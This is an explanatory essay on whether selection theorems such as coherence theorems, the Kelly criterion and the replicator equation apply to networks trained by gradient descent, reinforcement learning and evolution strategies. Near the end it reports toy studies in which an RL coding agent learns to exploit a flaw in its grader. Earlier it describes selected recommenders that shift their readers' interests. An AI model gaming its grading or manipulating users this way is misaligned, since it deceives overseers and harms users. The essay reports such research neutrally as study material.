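# Do selection theorems apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

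## What selection theorems say and how networks are trained

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent is selected for, or does well, across a broad class of environments. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a trading firm or a chess program. The alignment researcher John Wentworth introduced the term in *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, September 2021) and named three processes that do the selecting: natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability. The idea appealed to people working on AI safety because it offered a way to predict features of systems not yet built. If every agent that succeeds widely enough must have a certain feature, and training produces agents that succeed this widely, then trained systems will have the feature whatever their design. Today's AI systems are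 neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the prediction's reliability depends on how closely gradient descent matches the kind of selection the theorems describe.

Wentworth wanted the theorems to determine what he calls the type signature of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature is the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. For example, "add one" and "multiply by two" share a signature because both turn a number into a number. An agent's signature covers its main parts (such as a goal or a model of the world), the data structure that can represent each part, what passes between the parts and the environment, and how these map onto the physical system. A typical theorem assumes part of the signature and derives a little more of it.

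*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a beginner's guide to the programme, describes an engineer building robots to mop and polish floors. One prototype rates a bare floor as cleaner with polish and a polished floor as cleaner without it, so it spends the day applying polish and taking it off. Another mops, polishes and moves to the next room. If the engineer keeps the better cleaner each time and scraps the other, the remaining robots will have goals that rank the states of a room consistently, even if the engineer never looks at how the robots represent those goals. This is selection on outcomes, which means keeping or copying whole variants according to how well they did overall.

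Wentworth grouped several older results under the new name. One is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. If a gambler wins an even-money bet 60% of the time, staking everything on each round gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round, but the chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Staking a fifth of one's wealth each time, as the Kelly criterion recommends, maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the typical fortune then grows by about 2% a round. If many gamblers play for long enough, the money ends up with those who stake close to a fifth, so the game literally selects for that strategy. Newer results concern the agent's internal structure. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with good average performance must have a model of the world and a form of memory.

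### Coherence, and what it takes for granted

The best-known group in Wentworth's collection, the coherence theorems, has a looser connection with selection. Writers usually introduce these theorems with a story about someone whose preferences form a circle. In the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). You could instead have an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). You prefer A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth the slightly lower pay, but you prefer C to A because the difference in pay between them is large. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean lets you swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You end up with the contract you started with and $60 less.

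No assignment of numbers to the contracts can describe these preferences, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. The coherence theorems generalize the point to choices under uncertainty. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Under the theorems' assumptions, any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. This means there is a number u(o) for each outcome o, and a probability p(o|a) of that outcome given each action a, such that the agent always takes an action that maximizes Σ p(o|a)·u(o).

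If you know the dean's whole plan in advance, you can escape it by reasoning backwards. You would pay to return to A at the third offer, so accepting the second means ending up with A minus the bribes, which you like less than C. You therefore take the first trade, refuse the second and keep C. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the standard version of the argument, but gives other sequences of offers in which even an agent with foresight pays, at the first step, for something it could have kept for free.

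Even with that repair, the argument involves no population or training run, and nothing in it dies out or gets copied. Wentworth acknowledges that his own examples, the coherence theorems, are not directly about selection. They show that one strategy dominates another, and he says we should then expect selection to favour the dominant strategy, "all else equal". The argument also needs the dean to turn up, because someone with circular preferences loses nothing if they never meet a person willing to exploit them.

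Rohin Shah, a researcher who had earlier written an essay arguing that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, commented under Wentworth's post that these arguments need a further assumption. One example is that there is a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Without such an assumption, the conclusion is nearly empty. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The professor who goes round the dean's circle may enjoy going round it. If we assume that the professor wants money only for what it buys, that explanation is ruled out and the $60 counts as waste.

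The coherence theorems contain no claim about training, but it can reasonably be argued that training supplies the missing assumption. A system trained in an environment that scores its results will get low scores for going round in circles, so a preference for doing so should not last.

Wentworth largely agreed that the existing theorems assume too much. He thought humans lack a utility function because the theorems' implicit assumptions are too strong to fit humans, and that better theorems would have weaker assumptions. Shah then redrafted the summary to note that many coherence arguments assume an agent without internal state, which rules out humans. Shah also suggested in the draft that machine-learning training probably selects for agents that do not waste resources, so they might still be described as expected-utility maximizers. Wentworth objected that agents produced by machine learning,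 such as those trained by reinforcement learning on games, often have internal state too. Shah added the condition "if the agents don't have internal state" to the sentence about machine learning.

The condition matters because a network that carries memory from one step to the next might waste nothing and still fall outside the theorem. Such memory is a form of internal state, which is anything inside the agent that changes as it goes along and affects what it does next. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. No single ranking of the two pizzas explains this behaviour, yet the agent need not be following a dominated strategy. It refuses to trade in either direction, so a trader who offers it swaps for a fee makes no money from it. Such preferences depend on the path the agent has taken,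 and the earlier essay *Why Subagents?* connects them with systems that have hidden internal variables. Wentworth proposes treating these systems as a committee of several utility functions, where the agent accepts a change only if no member loses by it.

### From a theorem to a trained network

Applying any selection theorem to AI requires two premises. The first is the theorem itself, which has the form "if an agent succeeds to a given degree across a given range of situations, then it has a certain structure." The second, the bridging premise, is that training produces agents that meet the theorem's conditions. Together they imply that the trained network has the structure. A published proof can establish the theorem, but the bridging premise is a claim about a particular training procedure, so only experiments or separate mathematics about that procedure can support it.

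The second step is easy to overlook because some statements of the theorems assume it. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists four assumptions behind a simple coherence theorem. The first is that the environment selects agents for their ability to maximize a resource that is interchangeable and that an observer can measure. The others are that the agents represent states of the world, that their actions amount to bets, and that some component chooses among the bets. If all four hold, the best way to choose is to maximize expected utility with respect to the resource. The guide warns that people often invoke coherence theorems without checking that the assumptions hold.

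The bridging premise holds in full only if three things are true of training. The first is that training selects on outcomes. Some selection theorems start from a mechanism that keeps some agents and drops others, as the betting table does with gamblers. Many more start from a criterion, such as "not open to exploitation", and leave the reader to find a process that enforces it. The engineer with the mopping robots enforces a criterion by comparing finished robots. Gradient descent keeps adjusting a single network, so any comparison between finished variants has to come from somewhere else.

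Selection theorems also range over broad classes of environments or bets, because a theorem can rule out a defect only if the agent sometimes meets a situation in which the defect makes it do worse. A broader class makes a theorem easier to prove, because it includes more situations that could expose a defect. It also makes the theorem harder to apply, because real training must have covered all of those situations, or at least produced an agent that would do well in all of them.

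The last part is closeness to the optimum. Wentworth's follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), observes that most existing selection theorems show that a system without the structure is suboptimal in some way. Training may still produce a system that is slightly suboptimal. Wentworth expected the important future results to be about broad and robust optima instead. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters reduce performance only slightly. Wentworth argues that natural selection and gradient descent can hardly find any other kind, since both have to reach a good design through similar designs. An optimum is robust if it survives small changes in the environment, which matters because real selection works from finite samples. This programme accounts for how the search works, but it was largely conjecture when he wrote the post.

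Others thought the details could be left out, and found selection theorems attractive for that reason. DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's original post on LessWrong, compared them to the theory of computational complexity. Any method of sorting n items by comparing pairs needs at least roughly n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever the programming language or hardware. DragonGod hoped that selection theorems would likewise hold for any architecture or training method, and that properties that hold in the limit of optimization would become more reliable as systems grew. The analogy suits the theorems themselves, but it gives less support to the bridging premise, because reading a network's code doesn't show that the network does nearly as well as possible across a wide class of environments, the way reading a program shows that it sorts by comparison. DragonGod also noted that large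 language models that have completed only their first stage of training do not look much like the agents described in the theorems.

### Training in outline

A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up most of the network's adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters until the outputs are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, divides training into two main stages.

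In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The dataset is fixed in advance, so the network's predictions don't affect which example comes next. The examples come from a probability distribution called the training distribution.

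A score called the loss measures how bad the predictions are. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes a small sample of the data and calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

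θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss on the sample and η for the step size. If one parameter is 2.0, its gradient is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the parameter becomes 1.95. The procedure repeats many times, taking another sample each time. Practical training runs use refinements of this rule.

The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained network into a useful product. Part of it continues the same kind of training on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. The other main part is reinforcement learning. The network produces its own outputs, such as an answer to a question or a sequence of actions in a computer environment, and each output receives a numerical reward, with higher numbers for better results. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely.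 The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models bigger. Whether a network trained on reward ends up aiming at reward is a separate question, and some researchers deny that it does.

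In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. A pretrained language model is also a policy in this sense, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better on the stated objective, usually the average reward. The training data no longer come only from a fixed dataset, because the policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next and what it is rewarded for.

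Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result. If the best policy would earn an average reward of 80 and the trained policy earns 72, the trained policy's regret is 8. Its normalized regret, which is regret as a share of the best result, is 10%. Many selection theorems include a condition on regret, so it matters which tasks are used to calculate it. A theorem's task family is the set of tasks or goals on which it assumes good performance, together with their weights. Suppose a family has 100 equally weighted tasks, each with a best score of 1, and a policy scores 1 on 95 of them and 0 on the other five. Its average normalized regret is only 5%, but its normalized regret on each of those five tasks is 100%. A theorem that requires low average regret may apply to this policy, but one that requires low regret on every task does not.

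Developers track losses and rewards during training, but they can't calculate regret from either without knowing the best achievable value. If a dataset consists of fair coin tosses written out as text, the best possible predictor gives each side a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. A network with a loss of 0.70 is therefore almost perfect, even though its loss is far from zero. For ordinary text or open-ended tasks, nobody knows the best achievable loss or reward, so developers can tell from a falling loss or a rising reward that the network is getting better, but not how much further it could improve.

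## How gradient descent on a dataset differs from selection among variants

To compare the two procedures, suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a rate θ, currently $2 per kilometre. The true rate is $3, and the data are three rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres that cost $3, $6 and $9.

To start a round of selection, we make four copies of the program and randomly vary the rate in each, which gives 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. Each copy predicts all three fares, and we add up its squared errors. The totals are 20.2, 16.9, 11.3 and 6.9. We keep the copy with the lowest total, delete the others and make four new copies of the survivor. These inherit its rate of 2.3, which the next round varies at random.

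A step of SGD starts with a single program and a batch of data, say the first two rides. The squared error on a ride of x kilometres that cost y dollars is (θx − y)², and its derivative with respect to the rate θ is 2x(θx − y). This is −2 for the first ride and −8 for the second, so the average is −5. With a step size of 0.1, the step changes the rate from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × (−5) = 2.5, without comparing the program with others or deleting any.

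Both procedures bring the rate closer to 3, and on a problem this simple they reach the same result. In a network with billions of parameters, the differences between them matter more, and some affect whether a selection theorem applies.

### What each difference changes

In the taxi program, any small increase in the rate helps. In a network with seven billion parameters, about half of all tiny random changes help, but only very slightly, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. If d is the number of parameters, only about 1/√d of a random change lies along the gradient, which here is one part in 84,000. SGD calculates the whole gradient for its batch, with a few times the computation needed to run the network once. It can therefore correct flaws far too slight to show up in a comparison of total scores, and in this respect training optimizes more strongly than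 selection does. But a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current parameters, so a proof that some better agent exists doesn't show that the network can reach it by a path along which the loss keeps falling.

The result of gradient descent depends on its path. Suppose the loss has a valley with its floor at 0.3 and, beyond a ridge, another with its floor at 0.1. If SGD starts in the shallower valley and takes small steps, it ends at 0.3. Selection on a population with members in both valleys would eliminate those in the shallower one. Natural selection also depends on its path because most mutations are small, so the contrast is sharpest with selection among very different variants, such as competing firms. The coherence theorems show that one strategy beats another, which is relevant to a market where both are present but less relevant to a network that has no gradual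 route from the worse strategy to the better one.

SGD also has no equivalent of extinction. Under selection, a variant that does badly disappears along with all its traits, whereas when a network does badly on a batch, its parameters move somewhat further than usual and training continues. Theorems that rely on ruin, like the one behind the Kelly criterion, therefore need some other basis for applying to training, and the natural one is the loss function.

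Selection also uses much coarser scores. Suppose the taxi program has a second parameter, a surcharge for night rides, and one copy happens to get a better rate and a worse surcharge. If its total error falls, it survives with the worse surcharge. Biologists call this hitchhiking. SGD calculates a derivative for each parameter from each prediction, so it can correct the rate and the surcharge in the same step. A text of 1,000 tokens gives a language model about 1,000 separate losses, whereas selection on the whole text would use a single number.

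For theorems about agents that act on their surroundings, the most important difference is that the network's outputs don't affect a fixed dataset. Even when outputs do affect later training data, plain SGD doesn't account for that effect, because it computes each batch's gradient with the data held constant.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate predictions are zero and zero. But if one particular prediction goes above 0.5, the other number stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. A program can therefore give up some accuracy now to gain more later. Programs trained by SGD alone almost never learned to do so. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and periodically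 overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to make this trade, although the loss was the same and SGD still trained them between rounds of copying. Selection favored programs that were benefiting from their own earlier bad predictions.

There is much less reason to apply a theorem about agents that steer their environment to a network trained by SGD on a fixed dataset than to one that also went through selection. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, because the network's actions affect its later training data.

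### Small mutations approximate a gradient

When the variants differ only slightly, selection among them and gradient descent become much more alike. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a very simple kind of evolution is, on average, gradient descent on the same loss. Their procedure uses a single network. Each round adds an independent, normally distributed random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every parameter. If the loss falls, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutation stays with probability e^(−βΔU) and is otherwise undone. A higher β makes mutations that raise the loss less likely to stay.

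With one parameter, the core of the proof takes a few lines. Let the slope of the loss be g, a positive number, and let the mutation be either +e or −e with equal chance. The move −e lowers the loss and always stays. The move +e raises the loss by about eg, so it stays with a probability of about 1 − βeg. The average move is then

½(−e) + ½(e)(1 − βeg) = −½βe²g

The two random moves cancel except for a small remainder, which points downhill and is proportional to the slope. Since e² averages σ², this is a gradient step with step size βσ²/2. For a slope of 0.5, mutations of 0.1 and β = 2, the average move is −0.005, a twentieth of the size of a single mutation. For a whole network, each round changes the parameters by

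−(βσ²/2) · ∇U + random noise

where U is the loss. If β is infinite, the network rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The proof assumes mutations small enough that the loss is almost linear over the distance of one mutation. It also assumes that the loss depends only on the parameters, which rules out data that respond to the network. The match holds for the average over many runs from the same starting point, while any single run includes noise. The averaging step is exact only for a bowl-shaped, quadratic loss. For other losses, it works as long as the runs stay close together.

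In their main tests, Whitelam and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a sine curve. In a network with 90 parameters, single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, except for some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs gave almost the same weights as gradient descent. Both tests used an infinite β. With a finite β, the noise was so strong that single runs looked nothing like gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it.

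Larger mutations broke the match, and the larger they were, the earlier in training this happened. Averaging more runs doesn't restore the match, because the average itself follows a different path. The network can still learn until the mutations become so large that it hardly ever improves. Whitelam and colleagues exclude more elaborate evolutionary methods from their result, such as those in which members of a population exchange information or the network's layout changes.

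Within these limits, two of the differences between selection and SGD largely disappear. Trial and error finds the direction of the gradient on average, though slowly and with a lot of noise. Scoring whole lifetimes instead of single predictions doesn't change the average direction either, because the gradient of a total is the sum of the gradients of its parts. Hitchhiking is therefore a form of noise. The remaining differences are large jumps, competition within a population, data that respond to the learner, and any difference in what the two procedures optimize.

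### Evolution strategies for language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to make the comparison on language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters with evolution strategies, a family of methods that goes back to the 1960s. Each iteration makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original model by a weighted average of the 30 sets of noise:

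θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/30) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is how many standard deviations copy i's score lies above or below the average of the 30. The update moves the model towards the noise of the better copies and away from the noise of the worse ones, and the method then discards all 30 copies.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared evolution strategies with gradient-based reinforcement learning, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, while GRPO raised it by 21.4 at best. One model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a final score of 37.3% with evolution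 strategies and 14.8% with GRPO.

Much of that gap probably came from how Qiu and colleagues set up GRPO. Neither method is consistently better at raising the score. When Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same puzzle, GRPO reached 56.4% and evolution strategies 53.0%. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, mostly by about four points or less. On a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that evolution strategies scored slightly higher on all four tasks they tested, as long as the method ran for 300 iterations.

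The two methods differ much more clearly in their weights. Hoy and colleagues found that 100 iterations of evolution strategies moved the parameters about 87 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Nearly all of this distance came from a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. In a pure random walk of T iterations with N copies, the squared distance is α²Td/N. For α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and d of about four billion, this predicts a distance of 87, and they measured 87.3. After 400 iterations, spread over four tasks, the predicted distance is 173 and they measured 173.0. The parameters also made a much smaller movement that resembles gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues derived this same split into gradient and noise. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two trained networks, so no ridge separated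 the two solutions in these experiments.

Two networks with similar scores on one task can behave differently on others. Abdi and colleagues found that performance on an older task fell by about 10% from its peak as training with evolution strategies continued, but stayed steady under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found that scores on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over four rounds of evolution strategies, while GRPO finished at 78.3%. However, evolution strategies did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions.

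Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that the large movement in the weights causes the forgetting. They traced the improvement on the trained task to the small share of weight changes that were larger, found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, and attributed the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. They also let the models make several attempts at each question. GRPO gave the larger gain on the first attempt, but in 15 of 18 comparisons it left the model less likely than before training to find a right answer within 16 or 32 attempts. Evolution strategies improved the average result both for one attempt and for many. A selection theorem whose only condition is a high score on the trained task applies equally to networks trained by either method, so it can predict only what those networks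 have in common.

Despite their name, evolution strategies do not select on outcomes, because no variant survives. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) recorded how often noisy copies of a network did better than the original. In the cases they report, the share of copies that did better fell to around zero partway through training, but the original kept improving. From then on, a procedure that kept whichever network scored best would nearly always have kept the unchanged original.

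Suppose the original model solves 80% of the puzzles and the copies solve between 70% and 74%. Noise this large does about the same damage in any direction, so every copy scores below the original. The noise in the best copies still tends to point partly in a useful direction, and a small step in that direction improves the original. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the original a small step toward only the best of the 30 copies. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average, because averaging cancels much of the noise.

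Dailey and colleagues consider this a new kind of optimization, distinct from gradient descent. But their analysis divides each update into a step along the gradient and noise, and for a seven-billion-parameter model the noise is about 15,000 times larger than the step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves that the update converges to the gradient as the number of parameters grows, if the noise shrinks fast enough. The success of evolution strategies on language models is therefore better evidence that a gradient can be estimated from scores alone than that training resembles survival of the fittest.

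### The Kelly bettor and the choice of objective

An optimizer that follows its gradient perfectly may still be optimizing a different quantity from the one selection favours. The Kelly game with the 60% coin is an example with a single parameter, f, the fraction of current wealth staked.

The mean gain in one round is 0.6f − 0.4f = 0.2f. This rises at the same rate whatever the stake, so a gradient method that maximizes the mean gain keeps raising the stake until it reaches 100%, where the first loss takes everything. Training on longer games leads to the same stake. Mean wealth after n rounds is (1 + 0.2f)ⁿ times the starting amount, which is also highest at 100%, because the rare gambler who never loses wins enough to keep the mean high even though all the others are ruined.

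Compounding follows the average logarithm instead:

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The last column below gives the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and wins exactly 60 of 100 rounds.

| Stake | Mean gain per round | Log growth per round | Wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | $4.50 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | $7.49 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | $0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | −∞ | $0 |

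Selection among lineages of gamblers, each with its own fixed stake, therefore favours a stake of 20%. After 1,000 rounds, a typical lineage that stakes 20% is about 160 times as rich as one that stakes 10%.

A gradient method finds the same stake if it maximizes log wealth, so the problem was the quantity being maximized, not the optimizer. The slope of G is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f). At a stake of 50% the slope is −0.4, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the stake to 46%. At 10% the slope is positive and the stake rises, and at 20% the slope is zero.

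The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) uses a similar coin game to show that maximizing expected reward can produce a policy whose wealth shrinks in the long run. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), a standard algorithm learned a winning policy for such a game after the researchers transformed the reward so that its average tracked long-run growth. Their method must record a series of returns before learning the transformation, which limits where it can be used.

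Language models are pretrained on a logarithmic objective. Suppose a gambler bets all their wealth on each next token, divided among the possible tokens according to the network's probabilities, and gets back a fixed multiple of the amount bet on the correct one. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth at the end of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, plus a constant. Lowering the network's loss is therefore the same as raising the gambler's growth rate. Reinforcement learning more often maximizes the mean reward, so a theorem about compounding may apply to pretraining but not to reinforcement learning.

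Selection doesn't always favour log growth either. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, consider copies of an AI agent that either carry out a task or follow a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only the copies that carry out the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that follow the rule do. If every copy always carries out the task, each has an 80% chance of reproducing, but the whole lineage dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies carry out the task and 20% follow the rule, although a copy's average chance of reproducing is then only 68%.

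This result depends on all copies in a lineage sharing the same draw. If each copy faced an independent draw, 80% of a large all-task lineage would reproduce in every generation, and that lineage would outgrow the mixed one. Luck is also shared within each Kelly lineage, because the lineage bets a single pot of money on a single series of tosses.

Gradient training can produce either result. A network trained on log loss to predict which action the environment will reward learns to output 0.8 and 0.2, which matches the best mixture. A policy trained to maximize its mean reward learns to choose the task every time. So before applying a selection theorem to a network, one has to check that the training objective and the theorem's measure of success have the same optimum.

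### Selection by developers

AI developers do select on outcomes, one level above SGD. They train several versions of a network with different settings, data or random starting points, compare the finished versions and drop most of them. The next project inherits the weights, code or settings of the versions they kept. Unlike mutations, many of the differences between versions are deliberate.

In the experiments with evolution strategies, the researchers themselves selected among variants. For each model they trained with reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues tried a grid of settings and kept the best. Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates for GRPO and used one. Abdi and colleagues reported peak accuracy, which means they picked the best point in each run. Training methods spread in a similar way, and GRPO became standard after the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used it.

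Such choices supply little information compared with training. If the scores of ten runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best run will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. Picking one run out of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. This is enough to favour one of a few existing alternatives, but an intricate internal structure has to come mainly from the gradient steps within each run. However, the choices accumulate as each model builds on earlier ones.

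Developers can also select on effects that the gradient leaves out, such as how users respond over several months. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service whose recommendations changed what its readers liked and which readers came back. SGD trained the recommender to predict clicks. When the researchers added population-based training with 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also shifted faster. Above 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ones trained with SGD alone.

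Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, mostly solved the problem in the test with two random numbers but did not work well in the news service.

The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change the readers, and it copied the best recommenders after every ten steps of training. In the simpler tests, unwanted strategies were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. A company that compared a few dozen finished runs a year would be selecting much more weakly, but it would still be selecting on the total outcome, as the theorems assume.

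## How far a reinforcement learning update acts like selection

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviours more common, so it looks much more like selection than learning from a fixed dataset does. When the policy is a small table of probabilities, one form of the policy gradient exactly matches a standard equation from evolutionary theory. The plain policy gradient does not, and the difference matters most when the best behaviour starts out rare.

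Suppose a coding agent has three ways of fixing bugs. It patches the symptom 90% of the time, which works for half of all bugs. It rewrites the whole function 9% of the time, which works for 60%. It traces the bug to its cause the remaining 1% of the time, which always works. A successful fix earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.514. The advantage of an action, A(a), is its average reward minus this overall average. That is −0.014 for patching, 0.086 for rewriting and 0.486 for tracing.

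### From sampled actions to the replicator equation

The table stores one adjustable number, or logit, y(a) for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(y(a)) / Σ exp(y(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. A policy gradient samples an action, compares its reward with the average and adjusts the logits. If the agent samples a, the logit of a changes on average by A(a)·(1 − π(a)) times the step size, and the logit of every other action c changes by −A(a)·π(c) times the step size. Averaged over all the actions the agent might have sampled, the change in y(a) is proportional to

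π(a)A(a) − π(a)·Σπ(b)A(b) = π(a)A(a)

The second term is zero because the advantages, weighted by the action probabilities, sum to zero. The factor π(a) remains because the agent samples common actions more often.

The natural policy gradient removes this factor. It limits each step by how far the probabilities move, whereas the plain gradient limits it by how far the logits move. Changing the logit of a rare action hardly alters the distribution, so the natural gradient allows that logit a correspondingly larger step, and y(a) changes at the rate A(a). For any change in the logits, the probabilities change at the rate

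dπ(a)/dt = π(a)·[dy(a)/dt − Σπ(b)·dy(b)/dt]

With A(a) in place of dy(a)/dt, this becomes

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)·A(a)

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator equation. It describes a population in which each type copies itself at its own rate, so a type gains share if its rate is above the population's average and loses share if it is below. With steps of finite size, the natural gradient multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηA(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2024), so for a table trained this way, reward is a reproduction rate.

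The plain policy gradient keeps the factor π(a), which gives

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)·[π(a)A(a) − Σπ(b)²A(b)]

The table below applies both equations to the coding agent. Proportional growth is an action's rate of change divided by its current probability.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Growth, natural gradient | Growth, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.014 | −0.002 |
| Rewrite | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.086 | 0.018 |
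| Trace | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.486 | 0.015 |

Tracing grows more than five times as fast as rewriting under the natural gradient. Under the plain gradient, rewriting grows slightly faster, because the agent tries it nine times as often.

This early difference changes the course of training. Under the replicator equation, tracing overtakes rewriting at time 5.5 and patching at time 9, and rewriting is never the most common action. Under the plain gradient, rewriting overtakes patching at about time 63, when tracing is still at 4%. Rewriting then climbs to about 65%, so an agent whose training stopped at that point would mostly rewrite functions. Tracing doesn't take the lead until about time 110. The order of events can be compared between the two methods, but the times can't, because each method would have its own step size.

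The plain gradient can even increase the probability of an action that earns less than the average, which the replicator equation never does. Late in the same run, the agent patches about 26% of the time, rewrites 65% and traces 9%. The average reward has reached 0.61, so rewriting, at 0.6, is below average. Its probability is still growing, at a rate of 0.002, because patching is losing probability faster than tracing is gaining it. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) derives a similar effect for GRPO, in which a less harmful action gains some of the probability that a very harmful one loses.

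*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that training forever with exact, plain gradients drives the probability of every suboptimal action to zero. Real training stops early, though, and may never sample the best action.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* applies the same equation to cheating. An agent can complete coding tasks faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the grading, which always works. If the two start out equally likely, the agent learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the agent first learns to work faithfully and switches to cheating only with further training. When gradients are estimated from small samples, some runs cheat early even from starting points that looked safe under exact gradients, because the agent happened to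 try the exploit in its first few steps.

The same factor makes the plain gradient slow to adapt when the best action changes. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with matching pennies, a game the learner wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw what every action would have earned, so sampling luck didn't affect the results. Hedge, a step-by-step form of the replicator equation, lost a roughly constant amount compared with always playing tails, however long the game lasted. The plain gradient's loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and in proportion to the number of rounds when a third action that always forfeits was added. By the time the opponent switches, the learner rarely plays tails, so the logit for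 tails rises slowly. Skipping the gradient through the softmax, a one-line change to the code, restored the replicator behaviour.

### What happens between equally good behaviours

Selection theorems imply nothing about features that don't affect success. Under the replicator equation, training preserves the ratio between answers that differ only in such features. If a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, the two correct answers end up at 60% and 40%.

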